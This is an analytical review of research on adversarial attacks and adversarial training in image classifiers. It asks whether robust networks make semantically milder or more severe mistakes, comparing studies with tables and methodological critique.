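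Jeanneret and colleagues, who also propose a training method against severe mistakes, tested these attacks on adversarially trained networks. One network, trained and attacked with a budget of 4/255, classified 31.40% of unaltered validation images correctly, and its mistakes had an average height of 3.21. Ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 12.33% but left the average height almost unchanged, at 3.20.

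That average hides most of an attack's effect because it includes the 68.6% of images that the network got wrong without any perturbation. Subtracting their contribution gives a rough average for the images that the network got wrong only because of the attack.

| Attack | Images changed from right to wrong | Average height of those mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 19.1% | 3.2 |
| Lower, h = 1 | 16.8% | 2.0 |
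| Greater, h = 6 | 13.0% | 4.0 |
| Node-based, h = 3 | 15.0% | 4.3 |
| Node-based, h = 5 | 8.9% | 4.8 |

These estimates fit the researchers' finding that node-based attacks raised the average by 0.86 to 1.67 over PGD. An attacker can therefore choose how severe the mistakes are, within limits, but fewer attacks succeed when the mistakes are more severe. Making a network mistake a frog for an oak takes a larger change to the image than making it mistake one kind of frog for another, and the change needed is often larger than the attack allows. Standard networks, in contrast, resist attacks so weakly that Ma and colleagues saw no such drop in success at 4/255.

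On average, the mistakes produced by ordinary PGD were about as severe as the network's natural ones. However, the two averages come from different images, because the researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. These images are presumably easier, and their second-ranked classes may be either closer in meaning to the correct class or further from it.

### Keeping perturbed images natural

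Another way to restrict an attack is to require that the perturbed image could have occurred naturally. Nobody can define the set of all natural photographs precisely, so *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses artificial pictures instead. Each shows a curve, and the network must decide whether it crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers. If an attacker changes these numbers instead of the pixels, the result is always a picture the program could have drawn, and the program can check whether the true label has changed.

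The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these pictures, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. An ordinary attack on the pixels, with an l2 budget of 0.15, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the underlying numbers never reduced its accuracy below 94.8%, however large the changes were. Large changes often changed the true label or made the picture easier to classify.

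In a second test, the researchers widened the set of natural images instead of narrowing the attack. They added random noise to the pixels during training so that slightly altered pictures were no longer unusual for the network. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84%, which means the error rate fell from about 87% to 7%.

The errors that remained were mostly on difficult pictures. Kindermans and Staats measured difficulty by how little the underlying numbers had to change before the curve gained or lost a crossing. About 6% of all pictures were within the smallest distance they tested, but 53% of the pictures that the standard network got wrong without an attack were. Pixel attacks fooled the standard network on easy and difficult pictures alike, but successful attacks on the network trained with noise were concentrated near the true boundary, as were its ordinary errors. They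 call such mistakes excusable because a person might also struggle to see whether the curve crosses itself.

If photographs behaved like these curves, attacks limited to natural variation would mostly make a network confuse a wolf with a dog that looks like one. But there are only two classes of curve, so the experiment cannot show which wrong class a network would choose. The defence also weakens as images grow. With twice the resolution and a budget scaled to match, accuracy under attack was 88.52%, and Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

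### When is the wrong class a related one?

Attacks tend to produce a class related to the true one when they set no target for the network that makes the mistake. The network's ranking of classes before the attack then largely determines its answer, and the classes near the top are usually related. A related answer is most likely if the attack stops as soon as the answer changes. Related answers are much less common when the attacker targets a distant class, excludes nearby ones, or adds the same pattern to every image. They are also less common when the network's second-ranked class looks like the true class but belongs to a different part of WordNet.

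None of these studies isolates non-robust features. A network's ranking of the classes before an attack depends on both robust and non-robust features, and we can't tell from a related wrong answer whether the perturbation added a pattern of the wrong class or only removed evidence for the true one. Kindermans and Staats say their results don't contradict the account of Ilyas and colleagues, and suggest that future work vary the non-robust features in a dataset directly.

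## Do networks trained to avoid non-robust features make more sensible mistakes?

Adversarial training is the usual way to stop a network from relying on non-robust features. Comparing the mistakes of a standard network with those of an adversarially trained one therefore indirectly tests how such features affect which wrong class a network predicts.

Experiments by Abreu and colleagues in 2022 suggested that adversarially trained networks make less sensible mistakes, although they call the opposite assumption intuitive. People can see most robust features, such as the outline of an ear, and barely notice the non-robust ones. If wolves and dogs seem alike to us because of what we can see, a network that uses only visible patterns should confuse wolves with dogs far more often than with trucks.

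### Six ways to train one network

Abreu and colleagues wanted to make household robots' mistakes less serious. A user may forgive a robot for putting a place mat in the dishwasher, but not for putting a phone there. The researchers presented the work at a workshop on trustworthy embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act in the physical world.

They trained six networks on CIFAR-100, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. One was a standard network. For another, they used ordinary adversarial training, with ten-step PGD and an l2 budget of 1. For the other four, they replaced the untargeted attack with one aimed at a related class. Given a training image x of class y, they took the five classes with the highest WordNet path similarity to y, picked one of the five at random as the target t, and computed

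δ* = argmin over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), t)

They then trained the network f to lower L(f(x + δ*), y), its loss for the true class on the perturbed image. For example, they might perturb a picture of a wolf towards "fox" but keep the label "wolf".

| Network | Training images | l2 budget | Label | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | – | True class | 200 |
| Adversarially trained | Pushed away from the true class | 1 | True class | 200 |
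| Low-budget targeting | Pushed towards a related class | 1 | True class | 200 |
| High-budget targeting | Pushed towards a related class | 2.5 | True class | 200 |
| Split labels | Pushed towards a related class | 2.5 | Half true class, half target | 300 |
| Staged | As for split labels, then unaltered | 2.5, then none | Split, then true class | 200 + 100 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The researchers tried the larger budget because small targeted attacks often failed early in training, when the network may still have represented the related classes very differently. A perturbation of 2.5 can visibly change a small picture, so they also tried splitting the label equally between the true class and the target.

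It isn't obvious that targeting should work when the label stays the same. A network that learns to answer "wolf" however hard the attack pushes towards "fox" is learning to avoid the mild mistakes the researchers hoped to encourage. Split labels make more sense, because they reward the network for treating wolves and foxes as similar.

The staged network starts with split labels and finishes with 100 epochs of standard training. The researchers suspected that non-robust features had helped keep the standard network's mistakes mild, and the final stage let the staged network use those features again.

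### Results on unaltered and attacked images

On unaltered images, the standard network's mistakes were the closest in meaning to the true class. The adversarially trained network's mistakes were considerably further from it, and they remained further than the standard network's when the researchers attacked both networks with large perturbations.

Targeting related classes without splitting the labels brought no improvement at either budget. Splitting the labels helped slightly, but the standard network still did better. The staged network closed part of that gap on unaltered images. Under untargeted attacks with l2 budgets between 1.5 and 2.0, it made the mildest mistakes of the six networks.

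The researchers chose that range to stand in for difficult conditions in general. Perturbations of this size are not always imperceptible. In their illustration, an attack adds a visible wheel to a ship and the network answers "automobile", which they call understandable. (CIFAR-100 has neither class, so the picture presumably comes from another dataset.)

### Results on blurred and otherwise degraded images

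They also tested three of the networks on CIFAR-100-C, a version of the test set with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and changes in contrast, each at five levels of severity. These corruptions aren't computed to fool a particular network, so they are closer to what a robot's camera might encounter. The table shows how many corruption types each network did best on, measured by the superclass share.

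| Network | Best at the lowest severity | Best at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 4 |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 6 |
| Staged | 8 | 9 |

Averaged over all 19 types, the staged network did best at every level except the lowest.

Abreu and colleagues conclude that networks trained to use robust features made semantically worse mistakes, and suggest that non-robust features may be more closely tied to meaning than people had expected. The counts at the highest severity don't fit this well. The staged network beat the standard one on 15 types. The standard network can have been ahead of it on only the other four, which must be the four where the standard network did best of all. The standard network must therefore have come last on the six types where the adversarially trained network did best.

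So under heavy corruption, the adversarially trained network did better than the standard one on at least six types of corruption and possibly as many as 15. The results on unaltered images, attacked images and the lightest corruptions support the claim that adversarial training makes mistakes worse, but the results on the heaviest corruptions do not.

The difference between the standard and staged networks at the lowest severity is also too small to mean much. Nineteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 8 about 65% of the time. A split of 15 to 4 is less likely to be luck, since coin tosses would be that uneven only about 2% of the time. However, several of the corruptions resemble one another, so they are not 19 independent tests.

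### How reliable is the comparison?

Abreu and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can make noticeably different mistakes, as Waseda and colleagues found using adversarial attacks. The phrase "considerably worse" suggests a gap too large to be chance alone, but we can't tell how large the gap would be for another pair of networks.

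They also trained only one network with ordinary adversarial training. Training several with different perturbation budgets would have shown whether mistakes become steadily more severe as networks use fewer non-robust features. A steady trend would be much better evidence than a comparison of two networks.

The staged network's success is harder to interpret. It trained for 300 epochs, while the standard network trained for 200, and nobody trained a network with 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training followed by 100 epochs of standard training. The improvement could therefore come from the related targets and split labels, from the change of method partway through, or from longer training. Longer training is probably not the whole explanation, since the network with split labels also trained for 300 epochs and did worse than the standard one.

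WordNet also supplied the related classes for training as well as the path similarity measure used to score the mistakes. The staged network had spent 200 epochs on labels that gave half the credit to a WordNet neighbour, so a good score is partly a result of learning those particular neighbours. The second measure, the superclass share, followed path similarity too closely to serve as an independent check. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the standard and adversarially trained networks, because neither used WordNet in training.

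The biggest weakness is that the researchers averaged each network's mistakes over a different set of images. Reporting accuracy alongside severity would have helped, but they give no accuracies for any of the six networks. A follow-up by Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2023), *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, does plot accuracy next to the superclass share, using a rearranged part of CIFAR-100. But it includes no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't retest the surprising result.

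### Could lower accuracy explain the result?

The adversarially trained network makes more mistakes on unaltered images, and these extra mistakes could raise or lower the average severity of its mistakes. The extra mistakes that Karthik and colleagues counted in other networks were mostly mild, which would lower the average and make a less accurate network look better. Evidence from a much larger collection of networks suggests that extra mistakes would raise the average instead.

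Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts mistakes by seriousness, and applied it to 962 networks. The program first sets aside answers that are arguably right. A picture labeled "ox" may also show a barn, for example, in which case "barn" is not really a mistake. It then tries a series of explanations for each remaining mistake, starting with the mildest:

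1. The wrong class belongs to the same superclass as a correct one. The researchers drew up 161 superclasses by considering whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the classes.
2. The picture shows something that isn't in ImageNet's list, and the network chose a similar class that is.
3. The object is an unusual example of its class.
4. The wrong class often appears together with the true one. One network answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask in the mountains with no skis in it.

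A mistake counts as severe if none of these explains it. The sorting is imperfect but reasonable. For one very accurate network, experts had already explained 378 mistakes by hand. The program classified 62 of them as severe and matched the experts' category for 73.1% of the others.

More accurate networks made fewer mistakes, and a smaller proportion of those mistakes were severe. As accuracy rose, this proportion fell roughly steadily for organisms, but for artefacts it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 80%. The proportion also fell faster with rising accuracy in networks trained on larger collections of images.

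On this evidence, an adversarially trained network should have a larger share of severe mistakes than a standard one because it is less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be large. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, list a standard ResNet-50 with an ImageNet accuracy of 75.80% and an adversarially trained one with 62.83%. A fair test would compare the adversarially trained network with a standard one that also gets about 63% right. Peychev and colleagues sort their networks by architecture, size and training data, but not by whether the training was adversarial, so their results can't show whether adversarial training has an effect apart from lowering accuracy.

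Lower accuracy could plausibly explain the result on unaltered images, but it can't explain the result under attack, where the standard network should be the less accurate one. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues classified no images correctly under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, and Abreu and colleagues used budgets up to four times as large. If low accuracy always led to severe mistakes, the standard network of Abreu and colleagues should have made the worst mistakes under attack, but its mistakes were milder than those of the adversarially trained network.

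A different effect of the averaging may explain this. Under a strong attack, a standard network gets almost every image wrong, including clear and typical pictures. An adversarially trained network still gets many of the clear pictures right, so difficult pictures make up a larger share of its mistakes. A network's second choice for a clear picture of a wolf is probably "fox" or another related animal, but for a badly lit wolf half hidden by a fence it could be almost anything. In their follow-up, Abreu and colleagues make the related suggestion that their own networks err only on unusual or misleading pictures until perturbations become large enough to affect more typical ones.

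Comparing the networks only on images that both get wrong would test these explanations. If the adversarially trained network's mistakes were still more severe on those images, the difference would have to come from how it ranks the wrong classes.

### Which classes do adversarially trained networks confuse?

Other researchers have found that adversarially trained networks make fairly sensible mistakes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* counted how often such networks mistook each class for each other class under attack, on six datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Most confusions were between classes with a similar shape or in the same superclass, and if one class was often mistaken for another, the reverse tended to be true too. For example, a network trained on house numbers often confused 6 with 8, and one trained on STL-10 almost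 never mistook a dog for a truck.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports the same tendency for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where semantically similar classes were more often confused under attack.

These findings don't contradict Abreu and colleagues, because neither comes with the same counts for a standard network. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* includes standard networks in an appendix, but only to compare how much accuracy varies between classes. On CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst class was 10.8 percentage points for standard training on unaltered images, and 52.8 points for adversarial training under attack. Per-class accuracy shows which classes are hard to recognise, but not what the networks mistake them for.

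The researchers list every prediction a network made on the 1,000 test images of cats, the most vulnerable class in CIFAR-10. The network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed version. Grouping the wrong predictions into animals and vehicles gives the first two rows of the table.

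| Cat images | Correct | Called another animal | Called a vehicle | Mistakes that stay among animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 710 | 248 | 42 | 86% |
| Attacked | 262 | 641 | 97 | 87% |
| White background, not attacked | 742 | 188 | 70 | 73% |
| White background, attacked | 403 | 442 | 155 | 74% |

Random wrong answers would stay among the animals 56% of the time, so 86% and 87% are well above chance. "Dog" alone accounts for about a third of the mistakes under attack. Ma and colleagues found that 80.0% of a standard network's mistakes under attack stayed in the right superclass. Their figure covers all ten classes and has a lower chance level, so the difference between 87% and 80% does not show an advantage for adversarial training.

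The researchers also removed all the dog images from the training set and retrained the network. Of 200 attacked cat images that the original network had classified as dogs, the retrained network classified 119 correctly. For many of these images, then, no other wrong class was close enough for the attack to reach. Whether a related class is available can affect how often a network errs as well as how severe its mistakes are.

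### Visible features can also mislead

The last two rows of the table show the results after the researchers replaced the background of every test cat with white. They had noticed that the cats whose images best withstood attacks had pure white backgrounds. With the new backgrounds, the network classified more cats correctly, especially under attack. But it also misclassified more of them as vehicles, and the share of its mistakes in which it chose another animal fell by about 13 percentage points. Under attack, it misclassified 76 cats as planes, up from 34, perhaps because planes often appear against a pale sky.

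Robust features may be patterns that people can see, but they need not be the patterns people use to decide what something is. A white background is a robust feature, for example, yet no person would mistake a cat for a plane because the wall behind it is white. The natural expectation that networks trained to avoid non-robust features will make more sensible mistakes conflates the two kinds of pattern.

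A second experiment, using handwritten digits, supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a background, and adversarially trained a network on these images. Under attack, the network's confusions depended on the backgrounds rather than the digits' shapes, so it could easily confuse two digits that shared a background even if they looked nothing alike. The backgrounds affected its answers to unattacked images much less.

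These experiments show that a network can make strange mistakes without non-robust features. They don't show that adversarially trained networks depend on backgrounds more than standard ones do, although the researchers say the digit backgrounds had almost no effect on the accuracy of standard networks.

### Do their errors look more human?

Adversarial training brings networks closer to people in some ways. Gavrikov and colleagues compared networks with people on 17 sets of altered or unusual images, such as silhouettes, sketches and low-contrast pictures. The images belonged to 16 broad classes, and four to ten people had classified each set. The table gives the average error consistency between each network and a person, as a percentage.

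| Architecture | Standard | Adversarially trained, l2 budget 3 | Adversarially trained, l∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.6% | 22.8% | 22.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.9% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 19.2% | 24.3% | 24.0% |
| XCiT-S12 (a transformer) | 19.5% | – | 24.1% |

The increase appears in every architecture and with both norms, which makes it more convincing than a result from a single pair of networks. Overall accuracy doesn't explain it, since the standard ResNet-50 averaged 54.5% over the 17 sets and the two adversarially trained versions averaged 53.0% and 53.1%.

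But error consistency does not measure which wrong class an observer chooses. An adversarially trained network could fail on more of the images that people find difficult and still choose stranger wrong classes. So this result is compatible with that of Abreu and colleagues, even though the two seem to conflict on whether adversarial training makes networks more humanlike.

One of the 17 sets contains pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an elephant with the skin of a lion. People named the class of the shape 77.55% of the time, the standard ResNet-50 17.42%, and the l2 version 43.98%. Adversarial training thus moved the network a good part of the way towards relying on shape as people do, so the natural expectation seems to be right on this point.

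The same network became much less humanlike in other respects. On pictures with altered contrast, its accuracy fell from 83.62% to 32.12%, while people scored 66.09%. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone does not make networks reason like people in all respects.

The pattern is weaker still in a wider range of networks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks' accuracy under attack with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human or animal vision. Average scores on the behavioural benchmarks, which compare a network's answers with people's, explained 7.1% of the variation in robustness at the smallest attack budget, 0.25/255. At 0.5/255 and 1/255, there was no significant relationship, and many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness.

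Gavrikov and colleagues compared the same architecture with and without adversarial training, whereas Hoak and colleagues compared networks that differ in many other ways. A weak correlation across 118 such networks could hide a consistent effect of adversarial training within each architecture. The two studies agree about shape, since benchmarks that test whether a network relies more on shape than texture were among the best predictors of robustness. Neither study measures how far a wrong class is in meaning from the true one.

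### When people make the same mistake

Error consistency ignores which wrong class a network chose, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) recorded it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a very large network on CIFAR-10 that classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an l∞ budget of 8/255. They showed three people, all members of the research team, the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. GPT-4, an AI model that can classify images from written instructions, served as a fourth rater.

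On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of these images, well below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. The researchers considered an image still valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (28%) were no longer valid. For about 280 of those (39%), the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

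If the three people had picked wrong classes at random, at least two would have matched the network about 3% of the time. So the attack had changed these images in a way that affected people's answers and the network's similarly. The researchers describe some of the images as clear pictures of the wrong class. Calling the network's answer a mistake is questionable in those cases, since the picture no longer matches its label.

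This is the best evidence here that such networks make more sensible mistakes, but it covers only about 11% of the attacked images that fooled the network, those for which most raters gave the same wrong answer. For most of the rest, the raters still recognised the true class.

Bartoldson and colleagues didn't run the same test on a standard network, but they cite two earlier findings that suggest a difference. One is that perturbations computed on networks without robust training fooled people only when the people had little time to look. The other is that people were easier to fool when the attacked network was robust. An attack on an adversarially trained network apparently has to change visible features, and those changes affect people too.

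The perturbations are comparable in size to those of Abreu and colleagues. An l∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR image allows an l2 change of at most 1.74, which is within their high range of 1.5 to 2.0. Some of the severe mistakes they counted under strong attack may therefore have been reasonable answers to pictures that had really changed. This would affect the adversarially trained network more than the standard one, since only attacks on the adversarially trained network need to alter visible features.

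Other evidence suggests that robust networks still categorise images differently from people. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between two classes for the pictures. Another 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

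Since there were only two options, guessing would give 50%. The classifiers were therefore a little over halfway from guessing to the level of agreement between people. The pictures were deliberately difficult for robust classifiers, so ordinary photographs might give a smaller gap between classifiers and people. The comparison also didn't include standard networks, so we can't tell from the gap whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people or moved them further away.

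### Which results conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared. An experiment can show that adversarial training makes mistakes more or less sensible only if it includes a standard network for comparison and records which wrong class each network chose.

| Work | Compares mistakes with a standard network's | Examines the class chosen | Result for adversarially trained networks |
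|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes | More severe mistakes on unaltered and attacked images, mixed results under heavy corruption |
| *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* | No | Yes | Mostly confuse related classes under attack |
| Gavrikov and colleagues | Yes | No | Err on more of the images that people get wrong |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | No | Yes | Sometimes share a wrong answer with most people |
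| Reznik | No | Yes, from two options | Agree with people less than people agree with each other |

Only the work of Abreu and colleagues meets both conditions, so the other studies can't directly confirm or refute its results. If 87% of an adversarially trained network's mistakes stay among animals, those mistakes are sensible by any ordinary measure, but the figure for a standard network might be 90%. The clearest conflict is within the 2022 results, where the adversarially trained network does worse than the standard one on unaltered images but better on at least six types of heavy corruption.

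A stronger test could use ImageNet. Gavrikov and colleagues used publicly available networks that share an architecture but differ in their l2 training budgets, which range from 0.01 to 5. Measuring the severity of these networks' mistakes on the images that all of them get wrong would show whether severity rises steadily with the budget, as it should if losing non-robust features makes the mistakes worse.

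## Why might imperceptible features carry semantic similarity?

In the 2022 experiments, a standard network made milder mistakes than an adversarially trained one, even though it could use patterns that people barely notice. Abreu and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that their staged training aligned non-robust features with meaning, so the network could rely on them when an attack or corruption degraded the robust ones. The standard network had no such training, so this can't explain its results. The second is that non-robust features are naturally related to meaning. That would explain the standard network's results, but not how a faint pattern could make a wolf resemble a dog more than a truck.

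### Small parts of visible things

A non-robust feature might respond to a small part of something people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call such features entangled with robust ones and contrast them with artefacts, faint patterns that predict the class but are independent of its visible features. A perturbation that added only the nose texture to a picture of a truck might look like noise, even though the texture comes from real dogs.

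If many non-robust features are entangled in this way, it makes sense that the standard network's mistakes are mild. Wolves and dogs have similar noses and fur, so a picture of a wolf contains many small details that also count as evidence for "dog". Adversarial training would discard some of those details.

To test for entanglement, Springer and colleagues trained one network on a random-label set and another on a shifted-label set. In both sets, non-robust features were the main features useful for predicting the labels. They tested both networks on robustified images, made by matching the internal representation of an adversarially trained network. If all non-robust features were artefacts, these images should not contain them, and the networks should do no better than guessing.

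| Test images | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-10, shifted labels | ImageNet-9, random labels | ImageNet-9, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Robustified, l2 budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Robustified, l2 budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Robustified, l2 budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Robustified, l2 budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
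| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The random-label results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence, because Goh got 23.5% from leaked robust features alone. The shifted-label results are more informative because robust features point to the wrong class, so a network that had learned only from them should score below 10%. Scores of 11% to 14% therefore indicate an effect, though a small one.

The effect seems larger on ImageNet-9, but the features were separated less well there. Springer and colleagues also made test images from a standard network's representation. An adversarially trained network classified 44.1% of them correctly on ImageNet-9, compared with 9.93% on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet-9 images still contained a lot that a robust network could use. The guessing level may also be too low if dogs outnumber the other groups, as they do in Restricted ImageNet.

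A more basic problem is that robustified images may also contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on such images still relied on predictive features that an attack could change. If the matching procedure left independent artefacts in the images, the networks could do better than chance without any entanglement. I think the experiment makes entanglement plausible, but it doesn't show how common it is. It also measures only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the networks' wrong answers were related to the right ones.

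Springer and colleagues also tested how widely networks share features. A standard network correctly classified only 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 images made from another standard network's representation, compared with 79.9% of those made from a network trained with a budget of 1/16 and 56.3% with a budget of 1. They suggest that larger training budgets progressively remove artefacts from these images, while entangled details may remain. They also speculate that more robust networks ignore some useful features, including some that withstand smaller attacks. If these networks ignore entangled details, their mistakes should become more severe as the training budget grows.

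### One perturbation for many images

Universal perturbations give a more direct view of what a faint pattern looks like. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, computed them by using gradient descent to lower the average loss for a target class t over many images:

min over allowed δ of E( L(f(x + δ), t) )

Most of the experiments used ImageNet-M10, which has ten classes such as "bird" and "truck", and perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 6. Ordinary perturbations look like noise even when magnified, but the universal ones contained recognisable dog heads, birds and outlines of cars.

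To check whether the network responded to these recognisable parts, the researchers cut 64 random patches from a perturbation and tested each one alone. The patches that most often produced the target class also looked most like it. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas ordinary ones did no better than chance (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels.

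This suggests that non-robust features can have a visible meaning, but such patterns seem to carry little of the class information. Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with ordinary and universal perturbations. New networks reached 74.5% accuracy on unaltered images after training with ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones. With an l∞ budget of 8/255, the figures were 78.7% and 26.5%. Shifting the labels lowered the 26.5% to 19.1%, which is still above chance, so leaked robust features can't account for all of the accuracy with universal perturbations.

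Accuracy fell as more images shared the same perturbation, from 74.5% with one image to 57.1% with two and 34.3% with 16. The perturbations became clearly recognisable only at around 64 images, when most of the useful signal had gone. Most of what networks learn from ordinary perturbations may therefore be unlike the faint bird heads or depend on the particular image.

Another result does not fit easily with entanglement. When the researchers amplified a universal perturbation for "bird", standard networks predicted "bird" more often, but an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. If the faint bird head in the perturbation were a weak version of something the robust network recognises, amplifying it should eventually have made that network predict "bird". The robust network may need a whole bird, or it may recognise birds by something else.

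"More semantic" here means that the perturbation looks like its target, not that the target is related to the true class. Mopuri and colleagues found that universal perturbations tend to produce wrong classes distant from the true one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) observe in *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that perturbations contain dominant features and that images behave like noise to them, which would explain why the original image matters less.

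### Texture that related classes share

Non-robust features could also carry semantic similarity without being part of anything people recognise. Related classes may share fine texture, so that one faint pattern marks a whole superclass. The earlier wolf image had logits of 5.0 for "wolf", 4.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck", and a texture that wolves and dogs share contributed 2.0, 1.8 and −1.5 to these. Without that texture, the logits are 3.0, 2.4 and 0.5. The gap between "wolf" and "dog" barely changes, from 0.8 to 0.6, but the gap between "wolf" and "truck" falls from 6 to 2.5, so a network that can't use the texture is much closer to calling the wolf a truck.

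ImageNet-M10 offers some indirect support. Each of its ten classes combines six ImageNet classes, so a single universal perturbation for "bird" represents a group of species. But when Park and colleagues trained a network to tell all 60 original classes apart, the perturbations for the six kinds of bird looked different. One had the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich. A faint pattern can therefore mark a superclass when the labels group its members together, but networks trained on separate classes, like those of Abreu and colleagues, need not use the same pattern for every member.

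Abreu and colleagues later built a version of CIFAR-100 with arbitrary relationships between classes, so that related classes need not look alike. Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks on it would show whether the standard network's advantage depends on visual resemblance. Determining whether texture or shape is responsible would require classes that share a texture but not a shape.

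### Overlapping directions

A related account concerns how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that stand for the features can't then all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading for feature j as

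aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own activation, the sum runs over the other features i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how far the directions overlap. In their account, correlations in the data constrain how the network arranges these directions, and the arrangement determines which perturbations succeed.

Suppose the directions for three classes all have length 1, and "wolf" overlaps with "dog" by 0.6 and with "truck" by 0.1. A representation that points exactly along "wolf" then has scores of 1 for "wolf", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". Its distance to the boundary with another class is the gap in scores divided by the length of the difference between the two directions. This distance is 0.4/0.89 = 0.45 for "dog" and 0.9/1.34 = 0.67 for "truck", so a smaller change is enough to reach "dog". If related classes overlap more, mistakes will therefore tend to be mild.

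In small artificial tasks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best perturbation from how the directions were arranged. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random directions had a similarity of 0. Attacks also transferred between networks 98% of the time when the arrangements were alike, and 5% of the time when they were not. They report similar structure in attacks on image classifiers, including ones trained on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that overlap between directions shapes attacks, but it doesn't establish that the overlap reflects semantic similarity.

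Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take almost the opposite view of how perturbations relate to meaning. They argue that perturbations look like noise because they push many features that are unrelated to the target but whose directions overlap with it. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the non-robust network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they measured superposition only indirectly, and the results also suggested that more robust networks have less of it.

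The two accounts lead to different predictions about mistakes. If adversarial training mainly removes overlap between unrelated features, mistakes should become milder, contrary to what Abreu and colleagues found. If much of the lost overlap was between related classes, mistakes should become more severe. The toy features of Gorton and Lewis have no meaning, so their experiments can't show which account is true.

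### How adversarial training changes distances

Adversarial training could also change which wrong class is nearest, even if non-robust features have no special connection with meaning. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions, centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread. A classifier that has learned a variance s₁ for the first direction and s₂ for the second measures the squared distance between two points as

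d₁²/s₁ + d₂²/s₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences along the two directions. Directions with little variance count heavily, because even a small difference along them is unusual. The attacker's l2 budget, by contrast, treats all directions alike. A direction with little variance can therefore be very useful and very easy to attack.

Standard training learns the true variances. To see what adversarial training learns, take one direction with true variance s\* and learned variance s. The attacker wants the image to look as unlikely as possible for its class, so it pushes the image further from the centre. Ilyas and colleagues show that the best attack multiplies the image's offset from the centre by λs/(λs − 1), where the budget determines λ and a larger budget means a smaller λ. The classifier then fits the spread that it sees after the attack:

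s = s\* · ( λs / (λs − 1) )²

Multiplying this out gives a quadratic equation, s² − (s\* + 2/λ)s + 1/λ² = 0. Its smaller root has λs below 1, where the formula no longer describes the best attack. The larger root is

s = s\*/2 + 1/λ + √( s\*/λ + s\*²/4 )

This is their Theorem 2 for a single direction. When 1/λ is 0, there is no attack and s equals s\*. Because 1/λ is the same for every direction, the learned distance moves towards ordinary distance between pixels as 1/λ grows and dominates the other terms.

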